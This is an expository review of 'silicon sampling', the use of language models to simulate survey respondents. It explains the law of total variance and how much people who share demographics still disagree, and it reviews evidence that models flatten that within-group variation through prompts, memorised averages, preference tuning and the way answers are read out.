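# Demographically Homogeneous Survey Samples and the Limits of Simulating Varied Human Preferences with Language Models

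## Simulated respondents and the two kinds of variation in a survey

Silicon sampling is the use of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to answer survey questions in place of people. A researcher gives the model a short description of a person, adds a question, and records the output as that person's answer. Repeating this a few thousand times with different descriptions quickly produces a file that looks like ordinary survey data, for little money. The practice is now fairly common. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), a sceptical set of lecture notes, mentions several startups and hundreds of research papers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a 2025 review of language models in survey research by Buskirk and colleagues, in which 34% of the papers were about silicon sampling.

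An ordinary survey sample is a set of people whom a researcher questions to learn about a larger population, such as all adults in a country. If everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, the researcher can work out how far the sample's average is likely to be from the population's average. A silicon sample, which consists of simulated respondents, has no such link to a population. Its errors come mostly from the model and the descriptions it is given, and adding more simulated respondents does not reduce them. In its code of ethics, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) reserves the word "respondents" for human beings and treats AI-generated answers separately. A simulated respondent is therefore a respondent only by analogy. The term refers to a language model's answer to a survey question, produced as if a described person were answering.

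The descriptions are usually demographic. A demographic group is everyone who shares the same values on some list of variables. Women in their forties form one group if the list is sex and age band, and adding education splits them into several. People in the same group can still disagree about nearly everything, and this disagreement is the source of most problems with silicon samples.

### From a profile to an answer

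The profile is the part of the prompt (the text that the model receives) that describes the person. It can be a few demographic facts, or as much as a full survey record or the transcript of an interview. A short invented one, with its question attached, might run:

> I am a 44-year-old woman. I am white and I live in Ohio. I finished high school and did not go to college. I go to church a few times a year. On a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), my support for a higher minimum wage is

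The text deliberately stops where a number should come next. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could follow, and here most of the probability should fall on numbers. The researcher can take the most probable number, draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, or keep all the probabilities and read them as the spread of answers among people who fit the profile.

Chat models need differently worded prompts from older models because they follow instructions rather than only continuing a text. When Bisbee and colleagues queried OpenAI's chat model in April 2023, they first got refusals and free-text answers. According to their *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, it helped to tell the model to answer "from this person's perspective" and to use only the political knowledge such a person would have. They then specified a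 table with one row for each target group and a column for the score.

A researcher can copy profiles one by one from real respondents or draw them at random from the known make-up of a population. Only copied profiles let the researcher compare each simulated answer with the answer of the respondent whose profile was used.

### GPT-3 and three American elections

The name and the basic method come from *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues. They worked with GPT-3, a text-continuing model that OpenAI released in 2020. They argued that the biases of such models were fine-grained and followed demographic lines, whereas other researchers had mostly treated them as uniform defects. On their account, the right description in the prompt would bring out the answers typical of the matching group. They called this property algorithmic fidelity.

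The best-known of their three studies was about voting. It used respondents from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, for the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The researchers turned each person's survey record into a first-person profile that gave their race, gender, age, ideology, party identification, interest in politics, church attendance, whether they discussed politics with family and friends, and, where the data allowed, their state of residence and feelings about the American flag. Each profile ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the speaker had voted for, and the researchers recorded the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two candidates' names.

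| Election | Republican share, ANES respondents | Republican share, GPT-3 | Correlation, person by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 |

The correlation is tetrachoric, a type designed for pairs of yes-or-no variables. It estimates how closely two underlying leanings would correlate if we could observe them on a continuous scale, and it is usually higher than a plain correlation of the same votes. The year with the highest correlation also has the least accurate vote share. GPT-3 could rank people by how Republican they were and still overestimate the overall Republican vote share by six points.

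In another of the studies, which used free text, GPT-3 listed words that a described partisan might use for Democrats and Republicans, and human judges guessed whether a person had written each list. They attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to a person. In the remaining study, GPT-3 was given a person's answers to a set of ANES questions in interview form and was asked to supply a missing answer. Across the sample, the associations between pairs of variables were close to those in the human data.

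*Out of One, Many* also reports that the simulated votes matched the real ones poorly for independents, people who lean towards neither party. The paper's claim is about the response patterns of groups, not about whether GPT-3 can reproduce particular individuals.

These results came from GPT-3, which is several generations old, and later tests have found much less support for the general idea of simulating respondents. Smith (2026), writing for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers look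 nearly universal.

### An average, a distribution, a person

Some of the disagreement about whether silicon sampling "works" comes from running together three different jobs.

Estimating a population average is the least demanding task for simulated respondents, because errors about different people can cancel out. A manufacturer who wants to know what buyers would pay on average for more laptop memory needs only that estimate. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* describes one such study, in which Brand and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to estimate what buyers would pay for storage and memory. The estimates were between 64% and 90% of what human buyers would pay.

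Describing the distribution of answers in a group also requires the spread: how many people answer 10, how many 50, and how many 90. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared the distributions of models' and people's answers to 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, depends on how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the other. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that this kind of comparison does not look at individuals.

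Predicting individuals means predicting which member of a group gives which answer. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict test in which the model receives a respondent's answers to one set of questions and has to predict the same respondent's answers to entirely different questions from the survey. The paper criticizes most evaluations for comparing distributions instead, which can make pattern matching look like real prediction of people. A model of one particular person is often called a digital twin, and *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that such twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they model.

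Argyle and colleagues' vote study doesn't fit neatly into one of these categories. They made a claim about groups, but their correlations pair each simulated vote with a real voter, so *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* classifies the study under individual accuracy.

Accurately simulating country averages is weak evidence that a model can predict individuals or estimate how far people within a country differ. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) illustrates this with the European Social Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. Simulated averages corresponded to the real country averages mainly because the profile named the country, and the rest of the profile contributed little. The paper accepts silicon sampling as an exploratory way to rank countries on topics where it has already matched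 real data well and no comparable survey exists. It rejects the method for predicting individuals and for estimating variation within a country.

### Between-group and within-group variance

A standard result in probability theory, the law of total variance, makes the difference between these jobs exact. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Once a researcher has sorted people into groups, the variance of all their answers splits into two parts:

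total variance = between-group variance + within-group variance

Or, with Y for a person's answer and G for the person's group:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the group averages, with each group weighted by its size. The second is the average of the variances inside the groups. The two terms sum exactly to the total variance, whatever the shape of the distributions.

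Suppose a population of two equally large groups answers the minimum-wage question. One group averages 40 on the 0–100 scale and the other averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. The overall average is 50, so each group average is 10 points away from it and the between-group variance is 10² = 100. The within-group variance is 25² = 625. Group membership therefore explains 100 of the total variance of 725, or about 14%.

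The figure is only 14%, even though a 20-point gap between two groups would be newsworthy in most polls, because the groups overlap a great deal. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped, a random member of the less favourable group gives a higher score than a random member of the more favourable group about 29% of the time. Knowing a person's group also helps little in guessing their answer, reducing the typical error (the root of the average squared error) from 26.9 points to 25.

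Suppose two language models simulate this population from profiles that state only the group. Model A answers every profile with the group's exact average, either 40 or 60. Model B draws each answer at random from the group's true distribution of answers.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with the real people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 26.9 | |
| Model A, group averages | 50 | 10 | 0.37 |
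| Model B, random draws | 50 | 26.9 | 0.14 |

Both models get the population and group averages right. Model A gets the distribution badly wrong because it has no variation within groups. Model B reproduces the distribution perfectly but is worse at predicting individuals, because its random draws are unrelated to who in the group holds which view. Given only a person's group, no model can do both well, because predicting individuals as accurately as possible requires suppressing the within-group spread, while matching the population's distribution requires adding it back as noise.

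The split also suggests why votes were a favourable place to start. Suppose two parties are equally large and 95% of each party's supporters vote for its candidate. If a Republican vote counts as 1 and a Democratic vote as 0, the total variance is 0.25, and party membership explains 0.2025 of it, or 81%. Argyle and colleagues' profiles included party identification, so the prompt already contained much of the information GPT-3 needed to predict votes. The match broke down for independents, for whom that information is missing. Most survey questions are probably more like the minimum-wage example than a two-party vote.

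The within-group variance depends on which variables define the groups. Suppose that the minimum-wage profiles also recorded union membership, and that this split each group into equal halves, averaging 30 and 50 in one group and 50 and 70 in the other. The between-group variance would rise to 200 and the within-group variance would fall to 525. The total would stay at 725, because the people are the same. Adding variables to a profile can move variance from within groups to between them, to the extent that those variables are associated with the answers.

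A homogeneous sample, one whose members are alike on one or more demographic variables, reduces the variation between groups. If a survey reaches only the group that averages 40, the between-group variance is zero, and the profile explains none of the remaining variance of 625. Every simulated respondent starts from the same prompt, so Model A answers 40 each time. Model B still shows the right spread, but its correlation with the real answers drops to zero. Both models would pass a check that compares only averages.

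Recht jokes that language models treat all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog as giving the same response, and then asks whether the fault lies with the model or with the questions fed to it. In a sample from a single group, the input is partly at fault, because no model can use identical profiles to tell people apart. A model could still, in principle, correctly predict the spread of answers from the group label alone. The questions for a sample of similar people are therefore whether the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones, and what a profile would have to contain before the model could predict who disagrees with whom.

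## How much people with the same demographics disagree

When a model gives every member of a group the same answer, its error is small only if the group is close to unanimous. Judging simulated respondents therefore requires knowing how much of people's disagreement remains among those with the same demographics. Usually most of it does, though the amount depends heavily on the question and on whether the demographic profile includes politics.

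### Alike in demographics, alike in preferences

Two hundred women aged 19 to 21 who study nursing at the same college are a demographically homogeneous sample, but the traits they share don't determine what they think about abortion or the minimum wage. Conversely, members of a residents' group that opposes a new runway share a preference but may have little else in common. Homogeneity is a matter of degree, because a sample can be similar in age but mixed in religion and income.

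Psychologists have relied on student samples for decades because students are cheap to recruit and easy to reach, but a long-standing worry is that they are too similar to each other. Hanel and Vione (2016) tested this in *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?* They used the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries, to compare 6,352 students with 78,385 other people in 59 countries. The twelve variables were the "Big Five" personality traits (such as extraversion and conscientiousness) and seven attitudes, including trust in strangers, confidence in political institutions and three kinds of moral judgement.

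For each country and variable, they calculated the standard deviation among students and, separately, among everyone else. The two sets of standard deviations did not differ significantly on any of the twelve variables. They also compared the spread of country medians to check whether students from different countries resemble each other more than the countries' general populations do. For trust in strangers, the spread was 0.31 among students and 0.32 among the public. For attitudes to sexual and personal behaviour, measured on a ten-point scale, it was larger among students (1.74 against 1.56), though again not significantly.

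Students' average scores were higher than the public's in some countries and lower in others, mostly by less than half a standard deviation, and Hanel and Vione found no reliable way to predict the direction. Chinese and Pakistani students differ by 1.38 standard deviations in openness to new experiences, but the general publics of the two countries differ by only 0.15. A researcher who compared one student sample from each country would have greatly overestimated the difference between the two publics.

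Groups can differ in their average preferences even when most of the variation is among people in the same group. By the law of total variance, if two equally large groups have averages half a standard deviation apart, 94% of the variance is within the groups. Restricting a sample to one group removes only the other 6%.

The comparison has some weaknesses. A non-significant difference does not prove equal spread, and the largest gap (0.36 in standardised units) was close to the significance threshold. There were only about 106 students per country. The personality data covered 25 countries and measured each trait with two questions, whose answers agreed poorly with each other. This noise adds spread to both groups and can hide a real difference between them. Students were younger and better educated than the public, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of age and education. Students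 in a national survey also come from many universities and subjects, so they are probably more varied than the first-year psychology students used in many experiments.

An earlier meta-analysis by Peterson (2001) found that students were more homogeneous than non-students. Hanel and Vione point out that its non-student samples were often another subgroup, such as housewives, so it did not settle how students compare with a whole population.

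### The case for narrow samples, and the objection

Most samples in psychology are convenience samples, made up of whoever the researcher can easily reach. The developmental psychologists Marc Bornstein, Justin Jager and Diane Putnick argue that if a convenience sample is unavoidable, a homogeneous one is often better than a mixed one, because it is clearer who the result applies to.

In the minimum-wage example, two groups of equal size average 40 and 60, so the population average is 50. A convenience sample with four members of the first group for every member of the second gives 44, which is wrong for the population and for both groups. A sample from the first group alone gives 40, which is right for that group. Restricting the sample this way removes the error caused by the mix of groups, but the researcher can no longer make claims about the second group. The estimate for the first group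 still depends on the volunteers resembling the members who did not volunteer, and matching on demographics cannot guarantee that.

Jager, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the argument in *Improving Generalizability of Developmental Research Through Increased Use of Homogeneous Convenience Samples* with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw many samples from an artificial population whose true values are known. They simulated adolescents' school achievement, using samples skewed by ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Homogeneous samples gave appreciably less biased estimates than mixed ones, especially when homogeneous on several factors at once. The improvement was smaller for associations between variables than for averages. They still consider probability samples, in which chance decides who takes part, the surest solution.

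Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, defends convenience samples on different grounds. Biologists study cells in genetically identical mice because uniformity reduces noise. Psychologists can likewise test a theory on a uniform sample, because if the theory is right, its prediction should hold there too. Sherman does not extend this defence to applied research, which needs a sample that represents the people it is meant to serve. Using simulated respondents to estimate what a public thinks is applied research in this sense.

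The objection to narrow samples is that they hide human variation. Kroupin, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2025), in *Inconvenience and generalization in building a better psychology*, accept much of Sherman's defence but warn that without broad generalisation, psychology will capture only "a narrow sliver of human cognitive variation". Moving the research abroad or online does not necessarily help. *Generalizability is not optional* also counts internet users and highly educated students in non-Western countries as narrow slices of humanity.

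Both sides can be right because they are concerned with different parts of the variance. A homogeneous sample can show how much its own members disagree, but not how far their average is from other groups' averages or whether other groups disagree as much. The second limit matters because Hanel and Vione found that the amount of disagreement among students varied with national culture. In countries that put more weight on tradition and group ties, students' views on sexual and personal behaviour were more uniform, but their ideas of what democracy means were more varied.

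Online panels such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people do small paid tasks including surveys, raise similar problems. According to *Characterizing Health Care Delays and Interruptions in the United States*, Mullinix and colleagues ran 20 experiments on Mechanical Turk and found that the results correlated at 0.75 with those from national probability samples. This is reassuring about estimates of the effects of experimental treatments, but it is weak evidence that these panels accurately measure how common an opinion is or how widely opinions differ.

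### How much a profile explains

Much of the evidence on what profiles can explain comes from annotation by these panels. Annotators label short texts, for instance by rating how toxic a comment is, and AI developers use the labels to train and test their systems. Several people rate each text, so researchers can see where they disagree.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten annotation datasets that include facts about the annotators. To each they fitted a mixed-effects regression, which in outline is:

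rating = effect of the profile variables + baseline for the text + remainder

The baseline accounts for some comments seeming more toxic than others to nearly everyone. The marginal R² is the share of the total variance that the profile variables explain. Hu and Collier give its range as 1.4% to 10.6%, though their table also includes a dataset at 0.5%. In a regression they ran for comparison, on the presidential vote in the 2012 ANES election survey, the profile explained 71.9%.

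These figures are not quite comparable because the election survey has one question, while the annotation datasets have hundreds or thousands of texts. Differences between texts add to the total variance, even though they aren't disagreement between people. The last column below corrects for this by dividing the share of variance that the profile explains by the share that the text does not explain.

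| What people judged | Profile | Text | Neither | Profile's share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of an email | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| Offensiveness of a Reddit comment | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% | 4% |
| Irony of a reply | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% | 11% |
| Toxicity of an online comment | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% | 14% |
| Social acceptability of an action | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% | 15% |
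| Presidential vote, 2012 | 71.9% | n/a | 28.1% | 72% |

The correction reduces the contrast, but most of it remains. Even in the annotation case where profiles explain the most, about 85% of the disagreement over a given text is between people with the same profile.

However, the regression only detects groups that give higher or lower ratings overall. If Republicans find one joke more offensive than Democrats do and another less offensive, the differences cancel out and the demographic profile appears to explain nothing. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a method that can detect such patterns. They trained Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small language model, to predict each rating from the text and the annotator's demographics together, then measured how much the demographics improved its predictions for new people. The improvement was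 generally small and statistically insignificant, except on a survey of American political opinions, where the demographics included political affiliation. One of the datasets had only 160 annotators, so the study could have missed a modest effect there.

When Sorensen and colleagues grouped annotators by the values that their earlier ratings implied, the groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Two of these value-based groups were enough to keep 60% of the usable information about individuals in a toxicity dataset and 51% in the opinion survey.

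Adding more personal facts also helps somewhat. Hu and Collier (2025), in *iNews*, asked 291 British Prolific users how strongly news posts affected them emotionally. A profile of 47 variables, including personality, mood and trust in the media, explained 15.2% of the variance, or about 18% of the disagreement over a given post. With so many variables and only 291 people, some of that fit is probably chance. A regression that used each participant's identity instead of the profile explained only slightly more in total (31.7% against 28.6%, texts included). Most of the disagreement therefore came from particular people's reactions to particular posts, mixed with noise, rather than from some people reacting more strongly to everything.

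### Why the vote is different

The contrast between votes and annotations comes partly from what people are asked. Someone who identifies with a party usually votes for it, but people have no comparable allegiance to guide their judgment of whether an email is polite. Political variables are not enough by themselves. The profile for the toxicity dataset in the table included political affiliation and several attitudes but explained only 10.6%.

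The rest comes from which variables the researchers counted. The election-survey profile included attitudes and behaviour, such as party and ideology, as well as demographics. In *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, Kim and Zilinsky (2022) used ANES data from 1952 to 2020 to predict which major-party candidate a person voted for, and checked the predictions on respondents the statistical model had not seen. Predictions based on age, gender, race, education and income were right 63.9% of the time on average. Adding religion, marital status, region and other demographics raised this only to 67.4%. Adding party identification to the five basic variables instead generally raised accuracy to at least 90% from 1996 onwards.

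These accuracies can be roughly converted to shares of variance explained, the scale used for the other results. If the two parties are equally large and the errors fall evenly on both, a guess with accuracy *a* explains (2*a* − 1)² of the variance in votes. That is about 8% for an accuracy of 63.9%, and 64% for an accuracy of 90%. Grouping people by demographics alone therefore leaves more than nine-tenths of the variance in votes inside the groups, so even voting looks much like an annotation task.

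Demographics have also not become more informative as American politics has polarised. Kim and Zilinsky found no significant trend in the accuracy of demographic predictions over nearly seventy years.

### Language models with the same variables

Hu and Collier also gave the profiles to language models, including the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and the open models Llama 2 and Tulu 2. Each model predicted individual ratings on four annotation datasets, with and without the annotator's profile. The profiles helped slightly and inconsistently. They reduced the average size of the larger models' errors on all three tasks that used rating scales, but GPT-4's predictions on those tasks explained slightly less of the variance with the profile than without it. Profiles helped most with texts on which people disagreed often but only by about a point, where a small adjustment is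 enough.

The clearer result came from 21 ANES questions, which the models answered for 600 respondents using two versions of the profile. The more variance in the human answers a regression could explain from the profile, the more the models' predictions explained. One of the best models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, captured 81% of the variance that the regression explained, even though only the regression had been fitted to the human answers. No model did better than the regression. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained almost none.

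These models are old, and a newer one might beat a simple regression by combining the variables in subtler ways. The 2025 result from Sorensen and colleagues suggests the gain on annotation tasks would be small. They trained their model on human ratings, and demographics still added little outside the political survey.

### Which questions leave the most variation inside a group

The share of variance that the profile explained ranged from 22% to 66% across the 21 election-survey questions, even though the people and the profile stayed the same.

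| Question (ANES, 2012) | Explained by the profile |
|---|---|
| Approval of the president's handling of the economy | 66% |
| Government services and spending | 48% |
| How often the respondent prays | 40% |
| Same-sex marriage | 33% |
| Adoption by gay and lesbian couples | 24% |
| Immigration checks on suspects | 22% |

People with the same party and ideology mostly agree on questions about the president, because these come close to asking which party someone supports. On specific policies and moral issues, between half and nearly four-fifths of the variance remains among people with the same profile. These profiles include political variables, and purely demographic ones would presumably leave more of the variance unexplained.

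Country divides people's answers internationally, somewhat as party does within the United States. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compares pairs of groups in the World Values Survey that differ in just one demographic variable, and finds that changing the country shifts the distribution of answers substantially more than changing any other variable it examines. How much country matters again depends on the topic. In Hanel and Vione's data, the general public's country medians had a standard deviation of 1.56 for attitudes to sexual and personal behaviour but only 0.73 for attitudes to dishonest or illegal behaviour such as taking bribes, both on a ten-point scale. A sample from one country therefore misses much more of the world's disagreement about the first topic than about the second.

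## Where a language model loses the variation within a group

Most of the disagreement in a typical survey is among people with the same profile. Simulated answers can lose this disagreement in the prompt, in the text the model learned from, in how developers trained the model, or in how a researcher turns its output into an answer. These causes need to be separated because a better model can't make up for information missing from the prompt, while changing how to read the output takes a researcher very little effort.

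### What the prompt leaves out

Identical profiles produce identical prompts, so nothing in the model's input distinguishes two members of a group who disagree.

Let Y be a person's real answer and G the profile, and write the simulated answer as f(G, ε), where ε is the random number that picks one answer from the model's probabilities. The random number has nothing to do with the real person, so

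Cov(Y, f(G, ε) | G) = 0

for every possible f. Within the group, the simulated answers don't correlate with the real ones. A more capable model has a better f, but the covariance is still zero.

When the simulated answers have the right range but the high ones go to the wrong people, the profile was too short. A short profile does not explain a wrong spread, however. If the real answers run from 0 to 100 and the simulated ones from 48 to 52, the fault is in the model or the readout.

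### Text about a group in place of text by its members

Language models learn mostly from internet text, whose authors rarely state their race, age or gender. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that this is a problem when a prompt names an identity. A blind person who writes about immigration will seldom mention being blind, so the words "a person with impaired vision" are more likely to call up text about blind people, much of it by sighted authors.

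To test this, they collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating a member, then measured which set the models' answers resembled more. They used four models from 2023 (Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons per identity for each question. When the question was what it is like to be such a person in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. Two political questions per identity gave 48 comparisons, and the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 32 for a non-binary person and 27 for a person with impaired vision, but only 15 for a White person. In one GPT-4 answer about immigration, the supposed speaker with impaired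 vision dwells on being unable to see pictures of the border. The researchers found no such effect on annotation tasks, where identities made little difference to anyone's answers.

Names provide a second test of this explanation, because a text gives its author's name much more often than it states the author's race. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved the models' answers closer to those of real Black men, and names had a similar effect for Black women. There were exceptions, including Black men on Llama 2, and names did not help in the same way for White men and women. These results fit the explanation reasonably well, but they concern what the answers say rather than how much the answers vary. An outsider's picture of a group can be wrong and still varied, so the loss of variation needs separate evidence.

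### Memorised averages

Published statistics can reduce the spread of answers more directly, because a model can repeat an average from its training data. *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?* (Dalloul and Pfeifer, 2026) compares five models (two sizes of Llama 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o) with three American surveys of inflation expectations. A Towards Data Science article by one of the two, *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026), summarises the results. Between 44% and 70% of answers in the human surveys were more than three percentage points away from the most common one, compared with almost none in the simulated samples. One Llama 3 model came within a point of the median in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations, but 95% of its answers fell within a two-point range, while the real answers in 2020 ranged from about −25% to +27%.

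The profiles in this study varied, so identical prompts cannot explain the collapse. Detailed profiles based on census data did not help, and neither did telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date or not to look up statistics. Dalloul and Pfeifer think the likely cause is that the models had memorised official inflation figures and news reports of the survey results.

They tested this by "unlearning", or changing a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) so that it loses particular information. They tried to make the model forget the monthly consumer price series and the published survey averages. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on this material, so the model becomes less likely to produce it. The other, negative preference optimization, treats the same material as answers to avoid. Both methods also used individual-level survey data to preserve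 the model's other abilities.

| | Exactly the most common answer | More than 3 points from it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of Consumer Expectations | n/a | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified | 92% | 0% |
| After gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| After negative preference optimization | 37% | 43% |

Both modified models gave more varied answers than the unmodified one, although their answers were still more concentrated than the real ones and slightly too high on average. Neither reproduced the differences between demographic groups. In a second test, with 30,000 simulated respondents, the unmodified model and the one with negative preference optimization gave every demographic group nearly the same average. The gradient-ascent model's averages differed, but in the wrong order. For example, it gave people with a college education the highest expected inflation, contrary to the human pattern.

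The second test replicated an experiment in which people read different pieces of economic information and then revised their expectations. Only the gradient-ascent model's answers varied with the information. In the largest subgroup of its simulated respondents, news about monetary policy lowered expectations by roughly as much as it had among real people. The model with negative preference optimization showed no effect, even though its spread in the first test was just as good.

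These results support the memorisation account but don't settle it. The individual-level survey data may have contributed to the wider spread, and making one memorised number less probable makes other numbers more probable, whether or not the model has any information about who would give them.

### Does training favour the typical answer?

Wang and colleagues also offer a general explanation for flattening, where simulated answers within a group vary less than the real ones. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in its training text, and score it by the probability it gave to the actual next word. Wang and colleagues argue that this scoring rewards the likelier output and discourages a wide range of answers. They expect flattening to persist in newer models trained the same way.

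The argument does not hold for a model that fits its training text well. Suppose that 60% of the relevant passages continue with "support" and 40% with "oppose", and that the model gives "support" a probability of *q*. Its average loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L(*q*) = −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

If 60% of the relevant text gives one answer and 40% gives another, a model that assigns probability *q* to the majority answer has an expected cross-entropy loss of −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*). This loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. At *q* = 0.99 it is 1.85, so the training objective heavily penalises too much confidence in the majority answer. A model that fitted the text perfectly would keep all of the text's spread, though that may still differ from the spread of opinion in the group, since most people never write about most survey topics. The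 objective does not favour a single typical answer, but always choosing the most probable word when generating text does.

The experiment behind the argument is better evidence that flattening happens than of why. Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people through Prolific and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. For each identity and question they compared 100 free-text answers from people with 100 from each model, using four measures of diversity:

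- the share of words and word pairs in an answer that appear in fewer than 5% of the other 99
- the average distance between answers, after a program has turned the meaning of each into a list of numbers
- the total variance of those lists
- the number of points on a five-point rating scale that appear at least once among the 100 answers

All four models' answers varied less than people's on every question and nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five scale points.

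On the scale-point measure, people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, so some of the gap could reflect the different raters. The text-based measures don't have this problem. A bigger problem for the causal claim is that all four models had been further trained to chat or follow instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of predicting text. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later training made the GPT models especially flat.

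Newer models still have this problem. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5's predictions of life satisfaction varied far less than people's real answers, although the spread changed by almost the same proportion from poorer to richer households as it did in the human data.

### Tuning towards preferred answers

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model by instruction tuning, which trains it on example answers and usually also on judgements of which answers people prefer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how this tuning affects the simulation of human answers across 20 datasets, ranging from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. A score of 100 means the model's distribution of answers matches the human one exactly, and 0 means it is no closer than an even split between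 the options. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8.

Across 13 base models and their tuned versions, the change in score from tuning varied with how divided people were on each question. Division was measured by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly between the options. Tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions with near-consensus. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. On a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24. Many ordinary political questions divide people more evenly than that, so tuning lowers the score on them. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.94, but this is for averages over bins of questions, and single questions must scatter more.

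Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by two ways of measuring the distance between distributions. Base training heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so it pushes the model to cover every common answer. Preference tuning measures the distance in the opposite direction, so a model can leave out one of several good answers with little penalty.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the two measures have the same minimum if the model can match its target exactly. The target also changes. In the standard form of preference tuning, the ideal result is

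σ(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where p(y) is the base model's probability for answer y, r(y) is the answer's rating, and β sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the base model. Take the 60–40 question again, and suppose the majority answer rates one unit higher, with β = 0.5. The odds go from 1.5 to about 11, and the majority answer's share from 60% to 92%. The variance of the answers falls from 0.24 to 0.08, even though the tuning has worked exactly as intended.

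*SimBench* also splits the average effect of tuning into two parts. Tuning reduces entropy, which lowers the score by 1.7 points, but its other effects, probably mainly better instruction-following, raise the score by 6.5. Tuned models are therefore better simulators on average, at least among larger models, but worse where people disagree most.

Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities (the probabilities of the answer letters) but asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the models differ in how their answers were measured as well as in their training. The base models' advantage on divided questions may also have little to do with information about people, since a model with no information about the group would do well on exactly those questions if it spread its answers almost evenly. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo,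 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) had already found something similar by putting questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 39 models. How well a model appeared to match a demographic subgroup, relative to other subgroups, could be predicted from the entropy of the subgroup's answers, whatever the model's training.

Further training does not have to narrow a model's answers. The Centaur models are versions of Llama tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 16.6 for ordinary instruction tuning of the same 70-billion-parameter base model, and both beat the base model. Centaur improved while largely keeping the base model's range of answers on questions that divide people, whereas ordinary tuning gained mostly on questions where people agree. So far no model has combined that range with the gains from ordinary tuning.

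All five leading models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when asked to simulate a particular group instead of the general population. The loss was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for those defined by gender (1.2). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ, so the loss on an ordinary questionnaire is probably smaller.

### Three ways to read out an answer

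For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can sample an answer from the model, record the token probabilities, or ask the model to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. Many samples from the same prompt will reproduce the token probabilities, but a single sample shows nothing about spread. The model generates the stated percentages as separate text, so they need not match the token probabilities.

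Early evidence showed that token probabilities were an unreliable way to read a model's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the order and labels of the options governed the models' choices. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) then showed that models could describe a group's distribution of answers better than they could produce it by sampling. An evaluation that relies on token probabilities can therefore substantially understate how much information a model has about a group.

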